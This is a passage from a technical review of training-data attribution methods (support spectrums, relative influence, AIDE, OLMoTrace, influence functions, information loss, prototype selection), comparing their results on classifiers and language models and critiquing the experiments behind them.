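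Comparing the chosen token with every alternative would take some 50,000 lists, so Agussurja and colleagues compute only general lists. These are less reliable, because a single class score can change while all the probabilities stay the same. The researchers could have compared the chosen token with only its four most likely alternatives, which would have taken little computation. Those lists would also address a more natural question, such as why the model wrote "California" and not "Washington".

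Generated text can be long, so the method is applied only to tokens with a high TF-IDF score. This score multiplies how often a word occurs in a text by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. "The" scores close to zero because it occurs in almost every document, while "RNA" scores high. This tends to select words closely tied to a topic, for which relevant training text is most likely to exist.

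The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on OpenWebText, an open imitation of its original training data with about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens, and searched that dataset. For Open-LLaMA, they searched only the Wikipedia part of its training data, about 7 million articles and 24 billion tokens, so there could be a better source for any of the model's tokens in the part they didn't search.

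### Relevant sources for "RNA", irrelevant ones for "California"

GPT2-XL produced a passage about the origin of life, in which researchers from two University of California campuses had found a new way to make the building blocks of RNA. The local end of the list for "RNA" contained passages from a 2009 *ScienceNews* article on how RNA got started, a 2016 *New Scientist* article on making a building block of life in space, and a 2013 BBC report on whether life came from Mars. The list for "molecules" included a *Wired* article on recreating life's first spark in the laboratory. Open-LLaMA gave similar results for "nucleus" and "atom" in a text about protons, with Wikipedia passages on nuclear charge and the discovery of the neutron.

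Generated text can be false even when the training passages identified as its sources are relevant. The passage about protons also includes the false claim that the proton is the smallest particle of an atom, although the electron is far lighter. Open-LLaMA also generated a definition of refraction as "the scattering of electromagnetic waves", when it is the bending of waves. The most local passage for "scattering" is from an article on atmospheric diffraction and describes radio wave diffraction as scattering. Perhaps the model confused the two terms, which would make this passage a useful clue, but nobody tested this.

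For "California", by contrast, the five most local sequences all ended in "the University of California" but were about organisations concerned with advanced AI, stone-tipped spears, a reconstruction of a Neanderthal woman, a 3D-printed robot and the Large Hadron Collider. Agussurja and colleagues concluded that the model had chosen "California" based on a few nearby words rather than the full context, and called this a spurious correlation.

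They then gave GPT2-XL four prompts that ended with the same unfinished sentence: "In a paper published this week in Nature Communications, researchers from the University of". One prompt was that sentence alone, and the other three each had a different topic before it. The table shows the probabilities, rescaled so that those of the five most likely tokens add up to one.

| Topic before the shared sentence | "California" | Likeliest alternative |
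|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | Washington, 0.18 |
| Materials for computer chips | 0.59 | Illinois, 0.16 |
| Black holes and merging galaxies | 0.59 | Washington, 0.12 |
| Switching single molecules with light | 0.54 | Illinois, 0.19 |

The rescaling overstates the model's confidence. For example, if the top five tokens had 60% of the total probability, a rescaled value of 0.59 would correspond to an original probability of about 35%.

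### Do irrelevant sources reveal a spurious correlation?

The follow-up supports part of the conclusion. The topic barely changed the probability of "California", so the model seems to rely mostly on the shared words for this phrase. But all four prompts share a full sentence, including the name of the journal, so the experiment can't show that only the last few words matter. The topic also had some effect, since Illinois became more likely than Washington when the text was about chips or molecular switches.

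The correlation may not be spurious. When the context shows only that some researchers work at a "University of" somewhere, "California" is a reasonable prediction because the University of California has ten campuses. None of the prompts named a place or person that would suggest another university. A harder test would mention Cambridge earlier in the text and check whether "California" was still the top prediction.

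Agussurja and colleagues suggest that "California" often follows the phrase "researchers from the University of" in the training data. They didn't count how often, although counting is now fast. Izzo used an index of the training text to compare Pythia's predictions with the actual frequencies of the next token. He measured the gap by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For a fifth of the sequences he tested, the distance was at most 0.0056. Most of these sequences, such as fixed pieces of code, had only one likely continuation.

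"University of" has many possible continuations, and Izzo found that models reproduce the frequencies of such varied continuations poorly, even after many examples. Among sequences that occurred at least 10,000 times, the correlation between how widely the continuations varied and the model's error was 0.81 for the largest Pythia model. A high count for "California" would therefore make the explanation more plausible but would not prove it. Counting also works only for the last few words of a prompt, since a full prompt about galaxies and black holes probably occurs nowhere else.

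The most direct test would be to remove training text and see whether the prediction changes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL themselves, so they could have repeated the fine-tuning without sentences that mention the University of California. Deleting only the five listed passages would probably not be enough, because the model could learn the same phrase from many others. Even if they deleted every such sentence, the model would keep whatever it had learned before fine-tuning.

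Irrelevant sources may also result from a flaw in the search rather than in the model. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented functions that always return the same answer, and added decoy documents that copied the wording of the test questions but concerned other functions. The model still answered between 78% and 99% of the questions correctly, depending on how many documents taught each function. Yet when the researchers ranked documents by how similar their final-layer states were to the question's, the decoys consistently ranked above the documents that taught the answer. Someone who saw only the top of that ranking would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on superficial wording.

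The comparison isn't exact, because a support spectrum compares states just before each occurrence of the chosen token, not at the end of each document. Gradient-based tracing has a related weakness. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* put questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats and compared the gradients in eight models. After a correction for noise, the average cosine similarity was near 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same kind of format, but near zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

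Agussurja and colleagues also change what they mean by "well supported" here. For handwritten digits, they took a long list as the sign of good support. For text, they judge support by whether the most local passages seem to be on the same topic, and they don't compare the lengths of the lists for "RNA" and "California". Many training sequences end in "University of California", so "California" might count as well supported by the standard used for digits.

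Topical relevance is hard to judge without a scale. The list for "genetic", from the same passage about the origin of life, contained texts on gene editing, transfer RNA, knots in DNA and the biologist Carl Woese. All of these texts are about genes or DNA, which makes them much closer to the topic than a 3D-printed robot is to RNA, but Agussurja and colleagues see little relevance in them. They suggest that the model may have reacted to the words "DNA" and "RNA" alone, and leave the case unexplained. The input was longer than in the "California" case, which is some evidence against the idea that irrelevant sources appear only when the input is short.

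### Page fragments at the global end

Longer lists in the appendix include examples from nearer the global end. For the next word "Einstein" after a sentence on the theory of relativity, the local entries are sensible and include a Wikipedia introduction to general relativity. Entries further along include a cast list with a character called Albert Einstein and a note about his sister. The entries at the global end are a description of a lunar crater near another named Einstein and two page fragments. One fragment is a string of category labels for novels set in Mississippi, followed by "Einstein", and the other is a similar string for nursing schools in Malaysia, also followed by "Einstein".

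The fragments look like the end of one Wikipedia page joined to the beginning of the next. They come last because the model gave "Einstein" the lowest probability there, since text about Malaysian nursing schools doesn't suggest the name. Because general lists for the same token share their global end, an explanation of "Einstein" in a text about violins would include much the same fragments.

Other lists end with a different meaning of the word, or with part of a longer word. The list for "scattering", which starts with physics, ends with troops and refugees. One of the most global entries for "atom" is a list of plants that breaks off at "Senna atom", probably the start of the species name *Senna atomaria*. Someone cleaning a dataset might want to find the joined pages, but none of these entries helps explain why a model wrote about Einstein or atoms.

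### Tokens that a model predicts badly

*On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction* (Li, Du and colleagues, ACL 2025) systematically examines such badly predicted examples. It starts from the same theorem as representer points and calls a training example a support sample for a token v if its representer weight for v, leaving out the constant factor, has an absolute value of at least 0.9.

So a support sample is an example that the model gets badly wrong. Either v came next and the model gave it a probability of 10% or less, or another token came next and the model gave v at least 90%. Despite the similar name, support samples have little to do with the support set. Samples of the first kind would mostly lie towards the global end of a support spectrum for v, while samples of the second kind can't appear on it because they end in another token.

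Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text that gave 2.37 million training examples. Of these, 54% were support samples. The proportion was 86% when the next token was a verb and 20% when it was punctuation. The word "and" had 18,657 support samples, while 58% of tokens had fewer than ten. Rare patterns were more likely to be support samples. For example, among names with the word ending "etts", the single occurrences of Burnetts and Corbetts gave support samples, but some of the 68 occurrences of Plunketts did not.

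To see what each kind of support sample does, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the last layer. The token "hens" had ten support samples, five of each kind. Without the five in which "hens" was unexpected, the loss on examples ending in "hens" rose from 0.24 to 16.73, so the model could no longer predict the word. Without the other five, which end in other tokens, that loss fell to zero, but the average loss over all training examples rose from 3.28 to 4.75 because the model now predicted "hens" where it didn't belong. This confirms that examples ending in other tokens help keep the model from predicting a word in the wrong place, and a support spectrum leaves these examples out. The researchers didn't retrain the model for this test, so it doesn't show what the model would have learned without them.

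In a second experiment they did retrain, keeping only the support samples, a random subset of the same size, or a subset that favoured examples with large weights but included some others. The table gives the loss on test text, where lower is better.

| Training examples kept | Only the last layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Support samples only | 5.64 | 6.57 |
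| Random subset | 5.18 | 5.47 |
| Subset favouring large weights | 5.13 | 5.69 |

Training on the support samples alone gave the worst results in both columns. Favouring them helped slightly when the feature map stayed fixed, but hurt when the model relearned its features. The model evidently learns much of its feature map from examples it ends up predicting well, and these have small weights in the last layer. Global importance in the representer sense is therefore a poor measure of how much an example matters for training the whole model.

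Li and colleagues also tested whether they could recognise support samples in advance. A small classifier given only gradients from the untrained model identified them with 80% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing "support sample". Gradients from the trained model raised the accuracy only to about 85%. A large weight thus seems to reflect how hard an example is more than anything particular to the finished model.

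The model in these experiments was weak, with a test loss of 5.08, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 160. For larger versions, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, between 47% and 54% of the samples in the same small dataset were support samples. This proportion fell as the researchers added training text, so it may be much smaller for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

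### Current systems for tracing text to its sources

Systems built since then search far more text than Agussurja and colleagues did. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its entire training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool keeps the matches whose words are rarest in combination, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Processing an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds. The programmer Simon Willison noted in November 2025 that the tool also works with Olmo 3, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

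A human expert rated the relevance of the documents on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document for each answer averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. After some adjustments, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 and 1.50. These scores are modest, but the "RNA" and "California" cases have no measurement of relevance. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the answer.

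Influence-based systems try to estimate causes, which takes more computing resources. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied one such system, TrackStar, to models with up to 8 billion parameters. TrackStar compared each query with all 365 million passages in the pretraining set, without first filtering them by keyword. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used compressed gradients to handle a model with 70 billion parameters, but it searched 3.8 million fine-tuning examples rather than the pretraining data. Once the gradients were stored, a batch of 1,000 queries took about 14 minutes.

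Retraining a small GPT-2 on parts of the data tested how well LoRIF predicts changes in the model's output. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.34, compared with 0.01 for similarity of feature vectors. A slower influence method reached 0.39 but needed 20 hours for a batch that LoRIF handled in under five minutes. Such retraining was impractical for the 70-billion-parameter model, so another language model rated the relevance of LoRIF's top example, giving it an average of 2.9 out of 5.

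Researchers now use these systems in practice. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes two researchers who used influence functions to find which kinds of training documents shaped Olmo's answers about beliefs, emotions and everyday moral choices.

Yu and colleagues' benchmark gives a clearer measure of accuracy because the right documents are known. It includes invented rules for sorting objects as well as the invented functions. The table shows the share of the right documents each method found, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. Guessing would find 1% or 2% of them.

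| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Final-layer similarity | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 59% | 6% | 19% |
| The same, with negative log-odds and top ten tokens | 100% | 100% | 55% |

Repetition made tracing harder. One version of TRAK found 88% of the right documents when each function had one document, but 7% when each had 50. This suggests that a phrase like "University of California" would be hard to trace, because the training data repeats it many times. Keyword search did well partly because the invented facts shared distinctive names and words with the questions.

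Keyword search does much worse when the output is very short, and a support spectrum explains just one token. *DebugLM* (2026), which trains a model to report which dataset an answer came from, also tested BM25 keyword search on ordinary models. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, BM25 never identified the right dataset.

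## Comparison with influence-based selection

In 2020, Barshan and colleagues introduced relative influence (RelatIF), which corrects influence-based selection for outliers and repeated examples. Like a support spectrum, RelatIF distinguishes a training point's effect on the whole model from its effect on one input, but the two methods combine these effects in opposite ways.

### Dividing influence by the global effect

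By the earlier influence-function derivation, giving training point i a small extra weight ε moves the parameters by about −ε H⁻¹∇L_i. The input's loss then changes by about −ε I_i, where I_i = ∇L · H⁻¹∇L_i is the influence and ∇L is the gradient of the input's loss. Plain influence gives every training point the same ε and compares the changes in the input's loss. Barshan and colleagues instead fix the distance r that the parameters may move, and let ε differ from point to point. A training point can then have any weight for which

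|ε| × ‖H⁻¹∇L_i‖ ≤ r

The input's loss changes in proportion to ε, so the change is greatest when ε reaches this limit. The most that training point i can do to the input's loss is therefore

r × |I_i| / ‖H⁻¹∇L_i‖

Since r multiplies every training point's score equally, it doesn't affect the order, and the result is a single ranking by influence divided by global effect. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its parameters. It divides the influence by the square root of the point's influence on itself. Both ratios amount to cosines, so they depend on the direction in which a training point moves the parameters but not on how far.

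Conversely, a support spectrum maximises global importance and sets a minimum for local importance. The threshold affects which training points are selected because each point either meets it or doesn't, whereas relative influence can scale any point's weight down until it fits the limit.

If Barshan and colleagues had considered only complete deletion, their limit r would also have remained. Each training point would then have a fixed global effect, and gradually raising r would admit points with larger effects. This would also produce a list, ending with the point ranked first by plain influence. Relative influence therefore gives a single ranking because it allows fractional weights, not because it defines "global" differently.

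### A product, a ratio and a threshold on the same points

The six blue training points from the earlier example show how the choices differ. The table lists the five that are in the general support set of the input at (2, 1), with the exact representer weights instead of the negated class score.

| Point | Global weight (1 − p) | Inner product with input | Product | Product divided by global effect |
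|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.31 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 2.24 |
| D | 0.24 | 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.20 |
| E | 0.05 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 1.42 |

The product is the representer value up to a constant, and D has the highest product. The last column applies the idea of relative influence to representer values. A training point adds its weight times its feature vector to blue's weight row, so the length of this added vector measures the point's global effect. Dividing the product by this length gives C the highest value. The support spectrum consists of A, B, C and D, so it includes D, the top choice by product.

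Adding a single outlier changes this. Suppose there is a seventh blue point at (2, −1), which the network classifies as red. Its weight is 0.88 and its inner product with the input is 3, so their product is 2.64, well above D's. C is still selected by ratio. In the spectrum, the new point beats A, B and C on both measures, which leaves only the outlier and D. With minus the class score as the global measure, A stays on the list, but B and C still disappear. An outlier with a fairly high inner product with the input can therefore occupy the global end of a support spectrum and also remove more typical examples from the middle.

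The ratio resists outliers because the global weight appears in both its numerator and its denominator, and cancels. Tailor and colleagues show that the same thing happens to relative influence in any network with a single output. The training point's error is a factor in both its influence and its global effect, so dividing one by the other cancels the size of the error but leaves its sign. They conclude that the score doesn't depend on the training label, but a wrong label can reverse the sign.

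The earlier set of twenty points illustrates both parts of this. For a blue input at (2, 1), the misplaced red point had about seven times the influence of an ordinary blue point, with the opposite sign. Under the second version, their relative influences are −1 and 1, respectively. The misplaced blue point at (2, −1) had about a quarter of an ordinary blue point's influence but only 3% of its relative influence.

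For two-class networks, relative influence could therefore replace plain influence as the local measure in the influence-function version of a support spectrum, but it takes more computation. For each input, Koh and Liang compute only one product with the inverse Hessian and reuse it for every training point. The denominator of relative influence must be calculated separately for each training point, so Barshan and colleagues compute all the denominators in advance with an approximate Hessian.

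### More specific examples with less global effect

Barshan and colleagues compared the top-ranked training examples for 10,000 test images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, plain influence selected only 2,704 different training digits, and the classifier assigned their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. The two versions of relative influence selected 8,582 and 8,776 different digits, with average probabilities of 0.93 and 0.94. Results were similar for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where relative influence raised the number of different images from 2,279 to about 8,300 and the average probability of the correct label from 0.43 to about 0.92.

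These counts show that the repetition largely disappeared, but not that the new examples explained the classifier's decisions. Choosing a random training digit for each test digit would have produced about 9,200 different digits, more than either version of relative influence did.

The individual examples are more persuasive. For the surname "Vasyukov", relative influence replaced the misclassified names with six Russian names ending in "kov", starting with "Gasyukov". For a photograph of a red truck misclassified as a car, relative influence returned several red cars of similar shape and shade, which suggests what misled the network. Barshan and colleagues expected users to find such examples more intuitive, but left a user study to others.

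They also tested how the selected examples affect the classifier. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, they deleted the top-ranked training digit, retrained the classifier with the same random seed and measured the changes.

| Method that chose the deleted digit | Rise in the test digit's loss | Movement of the parameters | Change in losses across the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
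| Relative influence, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The first two rises in loss have standard errors of 0.0023 and 0.0027, so the test doesn't distinguish them, but the global effects differ by a factor of about ten. This is good evidence that an example can matter to one prediction without being an outlier that affects predictions in general.

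A second summary of the same experiment shows a smaller improvement. Relative influence is meant to maximise the ratio of the change in the test digit's loss to the movement of the parameters. Barshan and colleagues calculated this ratio for each test digit and got an average of 0.31 for plain influence and 0.46 for relative influence, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.23. Dividing the averages in the table instead suggests an eightfold improvement. The two summaries can differ this much if a few test digits account for most of the rise in loss.

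Relative influence mostly selects different examples from a nearest-neighbour search. Its top examples overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26% to 35% on MNIST, depending on the length of the list, and by less than 6% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 neighbours had pixels similar to those of the test photograph but often showed a different subject. Neighbours in the network's feature space would have been a stronger baseline.

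Barshan and colleagues therefore solved much of the problem that Agussurja and colleagues describe, and did so four years earlier without a graded list. The list adds the globally important examples that relative influence leaves out, which is an advantage only if those examples help to explain decisions.

### Planted rules that relative influence misses

The best evidence that outliers can help comes from the class-outlier study by Nematov and colleagues. They compared explanation methods on three qualities, including relevance and explanation specificity. Relevance is the average similarity between an input and the training examples in its explanation. Explanation specificity, which they call "distinguishability", is how much explanations differ from one input to the next. It does not measure how well an input is separated from other classes. One of their measures of specificity is overlap,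 the number of examples that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either.

To test the third quality, correctness, the researchers planted three rules in the training labels of a spam filter. One rule labelled French text messages as spam. Another labelled messages as spam if they had fewer than 30 characters and contained a question mark. The last labelled messages with four digits in a row as "ham", meaning not spam. Each rule had exceptions. For example, the researchers added 110 French messages and labelled 88 of them spam and 22 ham. After training, the filter followed the rules on 83% to 92% of the relevant test messages.

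If the filter has learned that French messages are spam, the explanation for a French message should contain other French messages, including some that are not spam. Correctness is the share of listed examples that meet the rule's condition. The results below are for explanations with five examples.

| Method | Relevance | Overlap between explanations | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain influence | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
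| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Relative influence | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Across explanations of two, five and ten examples, correctness was between 0.76 and 0.82 for plain influence and between 0.2 and 0.3 for relative influence. The comparison mixes two tasks, because relevance and overlap were measured on photographs of dogs and fish, while the rules were in the text messages. It still shows that an explanation method can return similar, varied examples but miss the reason for a decision.

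Nematov and colleagues argue that correctness was low because relative influence excludes high-loss examples and favours low-loss ones. The planted rules made many labels ambiguous, so both the messages that followed a rule and the exceptions had high losses. The mathematics doesn't quite support this explanation. In a two-class network, the size of the error cancels, so relative influence no longer favours high-loss examples but doesn't penalise them. Correctness must then have been low because the network's similarity measure alone didn't separate French messages from other messages well enough.

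Plain influence's scores may also overstate how well it explains decisions. It favours high-loss examples for every input, and the planted rules created such examples. Some French messages might therefore appear in its explanations of English messages. This wouldn't affect correctness, which is measured only on inputs that meet a rule's condition. Counting the French messages in explanations of English ones would show whether this happens.

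A support spectrum might do better than relative influence here. A French message labelled spam that the filter fits poorly has high global importance, and for a French input it should also have high local importance, so few other examples are likely to score higher on both. But it could exclude other French messages, as the outlier at (2, −1) excluded B and C, and the reader might then see only one French message and miss the pattern. The exceptions would never appear, because they have the opposite label.

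Nematov and colleagues conclude that explanations shouldn't suppress outliers outright, since an ambiguous training example may be the best explanation for a similarly ambiguous input. This only partly supports a list that keeps outliers at one end, because their argument applies to outliers that resemble the input. The first entry of a general list is the same for every input of the class, whether or not it resembles that input.

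Average overlap could easily hide this repetition. Suppose a two-class network produces lists of eight examples, and lists for the same class share only their first example. Two lists for the same class would then have an overlap of one in fifteen, and lists for different classes would have none. If the classes are equally common, the average is about 0.03, the same as for relative influence in the table. Yet each of the two first examples would appear in half of all explanations. Nematov and colleagues also measure the probability that a given training example appears in an explanation, which would reveal the repetition.

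### AIDE keeps only the relevant outliers

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) turns this conclusion into a method. It first computes the plain influence of every training example and sorts the examples into four groups.

| Group | Effect on the prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Supports it | Same as predicted |
| Support by contrast | Supports it | Different |
| Oppose | Opposes it | Different |
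| Oppose by contrast | Opposes it | Same as predicted |

An example with a different label can support a prediction if its similarity to the input is negative. Training on that example then pushes the model's prediction for the input away from the example's label.

Within each group, AIDE discards all but the most extreme influences. The cut-off is three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) beyond the upper or lower quartile. From the remaining examples it chooses a small set E that maximises

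Σ (α|I| + βP) + γD

where the sum runs over the examples in E, I is an example's influence and P is its cosine similarity to the input. D is one minus the average similarity between the chosen examples, so it discourages near-duplicates. Nematov and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8 and γ to 0.5. A high β keeps an outlier out unless it resembles the input.

A weighted sum of global and local importance gives one compromise between the two, and varying the weights can still miss examples that a support spectrum includes. For the original six points, any positive weights would select A or D from the support set, because B and C lie below the straight line between A and D on a plot of the two measures. A rising threshold finds all four. That isn't always an advantage, since B is barely more local than A and much less important globally.

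AIDE shows different groups of training examples depending on the user's purpose. For a correct prediction, it shows the examples that support it directly and those that support it by contrast. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows the support and oppose groups, and for a wrong one, it shows all four groups. In one case, a network classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in the supporting dog photographs and in the opposing fish photographs, but not in the fish photographs that supported the prediction by contrast. This suggested that the network associated people with dogs, and the researchers found other misclassified photographs of fish that also contained people. A support spectrum would have shown only dogs, with no fish for comparison.

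AIDE clearly beat relative influence on the planted rules. Each cell in the next table gives correctness first for examples that followed the rule, then for exceptions.

| Method | French messages | Short questions | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Plain influence | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.52, 0.74 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Relative influence | 0.59, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.10 | 0.31, 0.15 |

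AIDE's advantage over plain influence is small except for short questions. The comparison also favours AIDE somewhat, because Nematov and colleagues chose its weights by trial and error on these tasks, and plain influence has no weights to adjust.

The user study of AIDE gives little evidence on whether AIDE is better than the alternatives. Thirty-three volunteers, ranging from beginners to experts in machine learning, viewed its explanations. Of these, 31 agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, 26 agreed for a wrong prediction and 24 for an ambiguous one. All 33 said that the contrast between groups helped.

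The study included no other method because, Nematov and colleagues explain, AIDE visibly gives more information than its competitors, so participants could have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Showing each participant only one method would have avoided much of this problem. The questions measured how well people felt they understood the model, although the researchers themselves warn that people often overestimate their understanding of complex systems. A stronger test would have been to ask participants to predict the network's answers to new inputs, with and without the explanations.

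### Rebuilding the input's gradient

More recent work moves the question from classifiers to language models and from single examples to the whole selection. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, judge a set of training examples by how well their loss gradients can reproduce the gradient of the text being explained. The reconstruction is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with no negative weights. The score compares the average squared length of the original gradient with the average squared error of the reconstruction, in decibels:

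score = 10 log₁₀ (squared gradient length / squared error)

At a score of zero decibels, the approximation is no more accurate than replacing the gradient with zeros. At 20 decibels, the squared error is a hundredth of the squared gradient length, and at −20 it is a hundred times as large as the squared gradient length.

The researchers fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a set of instructions and answers. They explained 1,000 test texts with examples from a pool of about 86,600. Two of their rankings, DataInf and LESS, estimate influence from gradients, and the third is BM25 keyword search. AIDE's groups require class labels, so this test uses only its weighted sum. The table gives the scores for ten examples.

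| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, or most shared words | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| AIDE | −20.7 | −20.4 | 22.1 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential, or fewest shared words | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With either influence estimate, the usual practice of showing the most influential examples did far worse than choosing examples at random, and showing the least influential ones did best. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this makes sense for explanations meant to support a prediction, because deleting the least influential examples is least likely to change that prediction.

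A simpler explanation is the size of the gradients. The weights must add up to one, so the reconstruction can't shrink a long gradient to fit. If the explanation is a single example whose gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long, the squared error is 81 times the squared length of the original, for a score of −19. An irrelevant example with a gradient close to zero would score about zero. A score of −22.9 requires the average of the chosen gradients to be roughly thirteen times as long as the original. Schoenegger and Roth report that other constraints on the weights didn't change the rankings much in preliminary tests, but they don't give those rankings.

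They also tested whether the score predicts the effect of training on the selected examples. They trained each model for one step on those examples and measured whether its original answer became more likely than after a step on random examples. Among selections that scored above zero, higher scores went with larger benefits (correlation 0.58). But this relationship came from keyword search, for which the correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 across the three models. For the two influence estimates, the correlations were all negative, from −0.06 to −0.42. The results therefore give little support for using the score to judge influence-based explanations, which receive such low scores.

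The test confirms that the most influential examples can be a poor set to show, even for modern language models. Researchers could also use it to examine a support spectrum with little effort. They could score a list, remove the entries at the global end and score it again. If the score didn't fall, those entries would add nothing to reconstructing the gradient. They might still show something useful about the model as a whole, but that would need a separate argument. Schoenegger and Roth warn that relevance alone doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model.

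Their results also support choosing varied examples. Choosing among the 100 most influential examples so that the selection represented the rest of them raised the influence-based scores by two to three decibels. Support spectrums don't enforce variety, so two nearly identical training points can both appear if one is slightly more important globally and the other slightly closer to the input.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

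Tailor and colleagues take a different approach to outliers by changing what a training example gets credit for. Their score, information loss, measures how much more uncertain a model would be about an input without a given example or group of examples. An ordinary trained network has fixed parameters and so gives no such uncertainty. They therefore approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each output. For a single training example, the score is

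½ log(1 + c² / (v(σ² − v_i)))

Here v and v_i are the variances of the output at the input and at the training example, c is the covariance between the two outputs, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. The training label doesn't appear in the formula, so a wrong label can't raise an example's score.

In the same notation, relative influence is c/√(v v_i). Both scores ignore the size of the training error, but they change in opposite directions for unusual examples, which have a high variance v_i because few other training examples constrain the output there. Suppose two examples each have a covariance of 0.1 with an input, the input's variance is 0.2 and the noise is 1. If the first example has a variance of 0.1 and the second, more unusual one has a variance of 0.4, relative influence falls from 0.71 for the first to 0.35 for the second, while information loss rises from 0.027 to 0.040.

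A support spectrum puts two kinds of outlier at its global end, because mislabelled examples and rare but correctly labelled ones can both have low class scores. Using v_i as the global measure would favour the rare examples without favouring the mislabelled ones. That might make the start of the list more useful to someone who wants to know what the model learned from unusual cases.

However, because information loss ignores labels and its score has no sign, it can't separate support from opposition. In the set of twenty points, it scores the misplaced red point at (2, 1) exactly as high for a blue prediction there as each of the nine blue points. A support spectrum avoids this problem because it includes only examples of the predicted class.

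Tailor and colleagues also choose groups one example at a time. Their faster method, information gain, scores each new example by how much it reduces the uncertainty left after the earlier choices, so a near-duplicate scores low. They tested how well the chosen images could replace the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With 500 images, or 1% of the data, a network trained on images chosen by information gain reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for those with the highest influence. Part of the gap arose because the influence-based selection was unbalanced between classes, but information gain still did better after the researchers corrected for this.

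Their most revealing test used deliberately wrong labels. They added a small black-and-white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each class, and changed the labels of those images. The network learned to give the wrong label whenever the pattern appeared. The right explanation for each new image with the pattern was therefore the 50 altered training images from the same original class. The table shows the average share of these images in each method's top 50.

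| Method | Share of the right images found |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer feature vectors | 98.5% |
| Information gain | 97.4% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 5.8% |
| Random | 1.1% |

The test is easy in one respect, since the pattern made the altered images very similar to each other in the network's last layer. But it shows that a wrong label doesn't always mean a high loss. The network had learned the wrong labels almost perfectly, so the altered images probably had small losses and therefore little influence.

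For the same reason, these images would be unlikely to appear at the global end of a support spectrum, even though they caused the decision. Any that qualified for the support set would more likely appear at the local end, so someone using the list to look for tampered data would have to check that end too.

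## Comparison with prototype-based selection

Prototype-based methods select typical training examples, regardless of how much they affected the model. A graded list could therefore start with a prototype, which would be more familiar than an outlier, provided there is a way to measure how typical an example is.

### Covering a class with few examples

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, treat the choice as a covering problem. They draw a ball of the same radius around every training example, and a prototype covers whatever lies inside its ball. They look for the set of prototypes that minimises

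(examples that no prototype of their class covers) + (times a prototype covers an example of another class) + cost × (number of prototypes)

Finding the exact minimum can take too long, so the preferred method is a greedy algorithm. It scores each example by counting the uncovered members of the example's class in its ball, then subtracting the number of members of other classes in the ball and a penalty for adding a prototype. At each step it adds the example with the highest score, and it stops when no addition would improve the total.

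With a radius of 1.35, the algorithm first chooses C from the six blue points used earlier, which covers A, B, D and C itself. E and F lie outside C's ball and need one more prototype each. C therefore represents A, even though the network classifies A as red. The algorithm uses only labels and distances, so the network's predictions don't affect the result.

Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. The first prototype was a 1 that covered 986 ones and four other digits. The most accurate set of prototypes kept 661 of the 731 twos but only seven of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones in similar ways. Classifying test digits by their nearest prototype gave an error rate of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% when using all the training digits.

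That set contained 3,372 digits, too many for a short summary. After the first 458, each new prototype added only itself to the cover. The other 2,914 digits were chosen because no earlier prototype was close enough to them, so they aren't typical examples. Setting the penalty for adding a prototype above one would prevent such additions, but the test error kept falling as the penalty fell. The most accurate set of prototypes is therefore not the best one to show to a person.

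### Matching the data and finding what the prototypes miss

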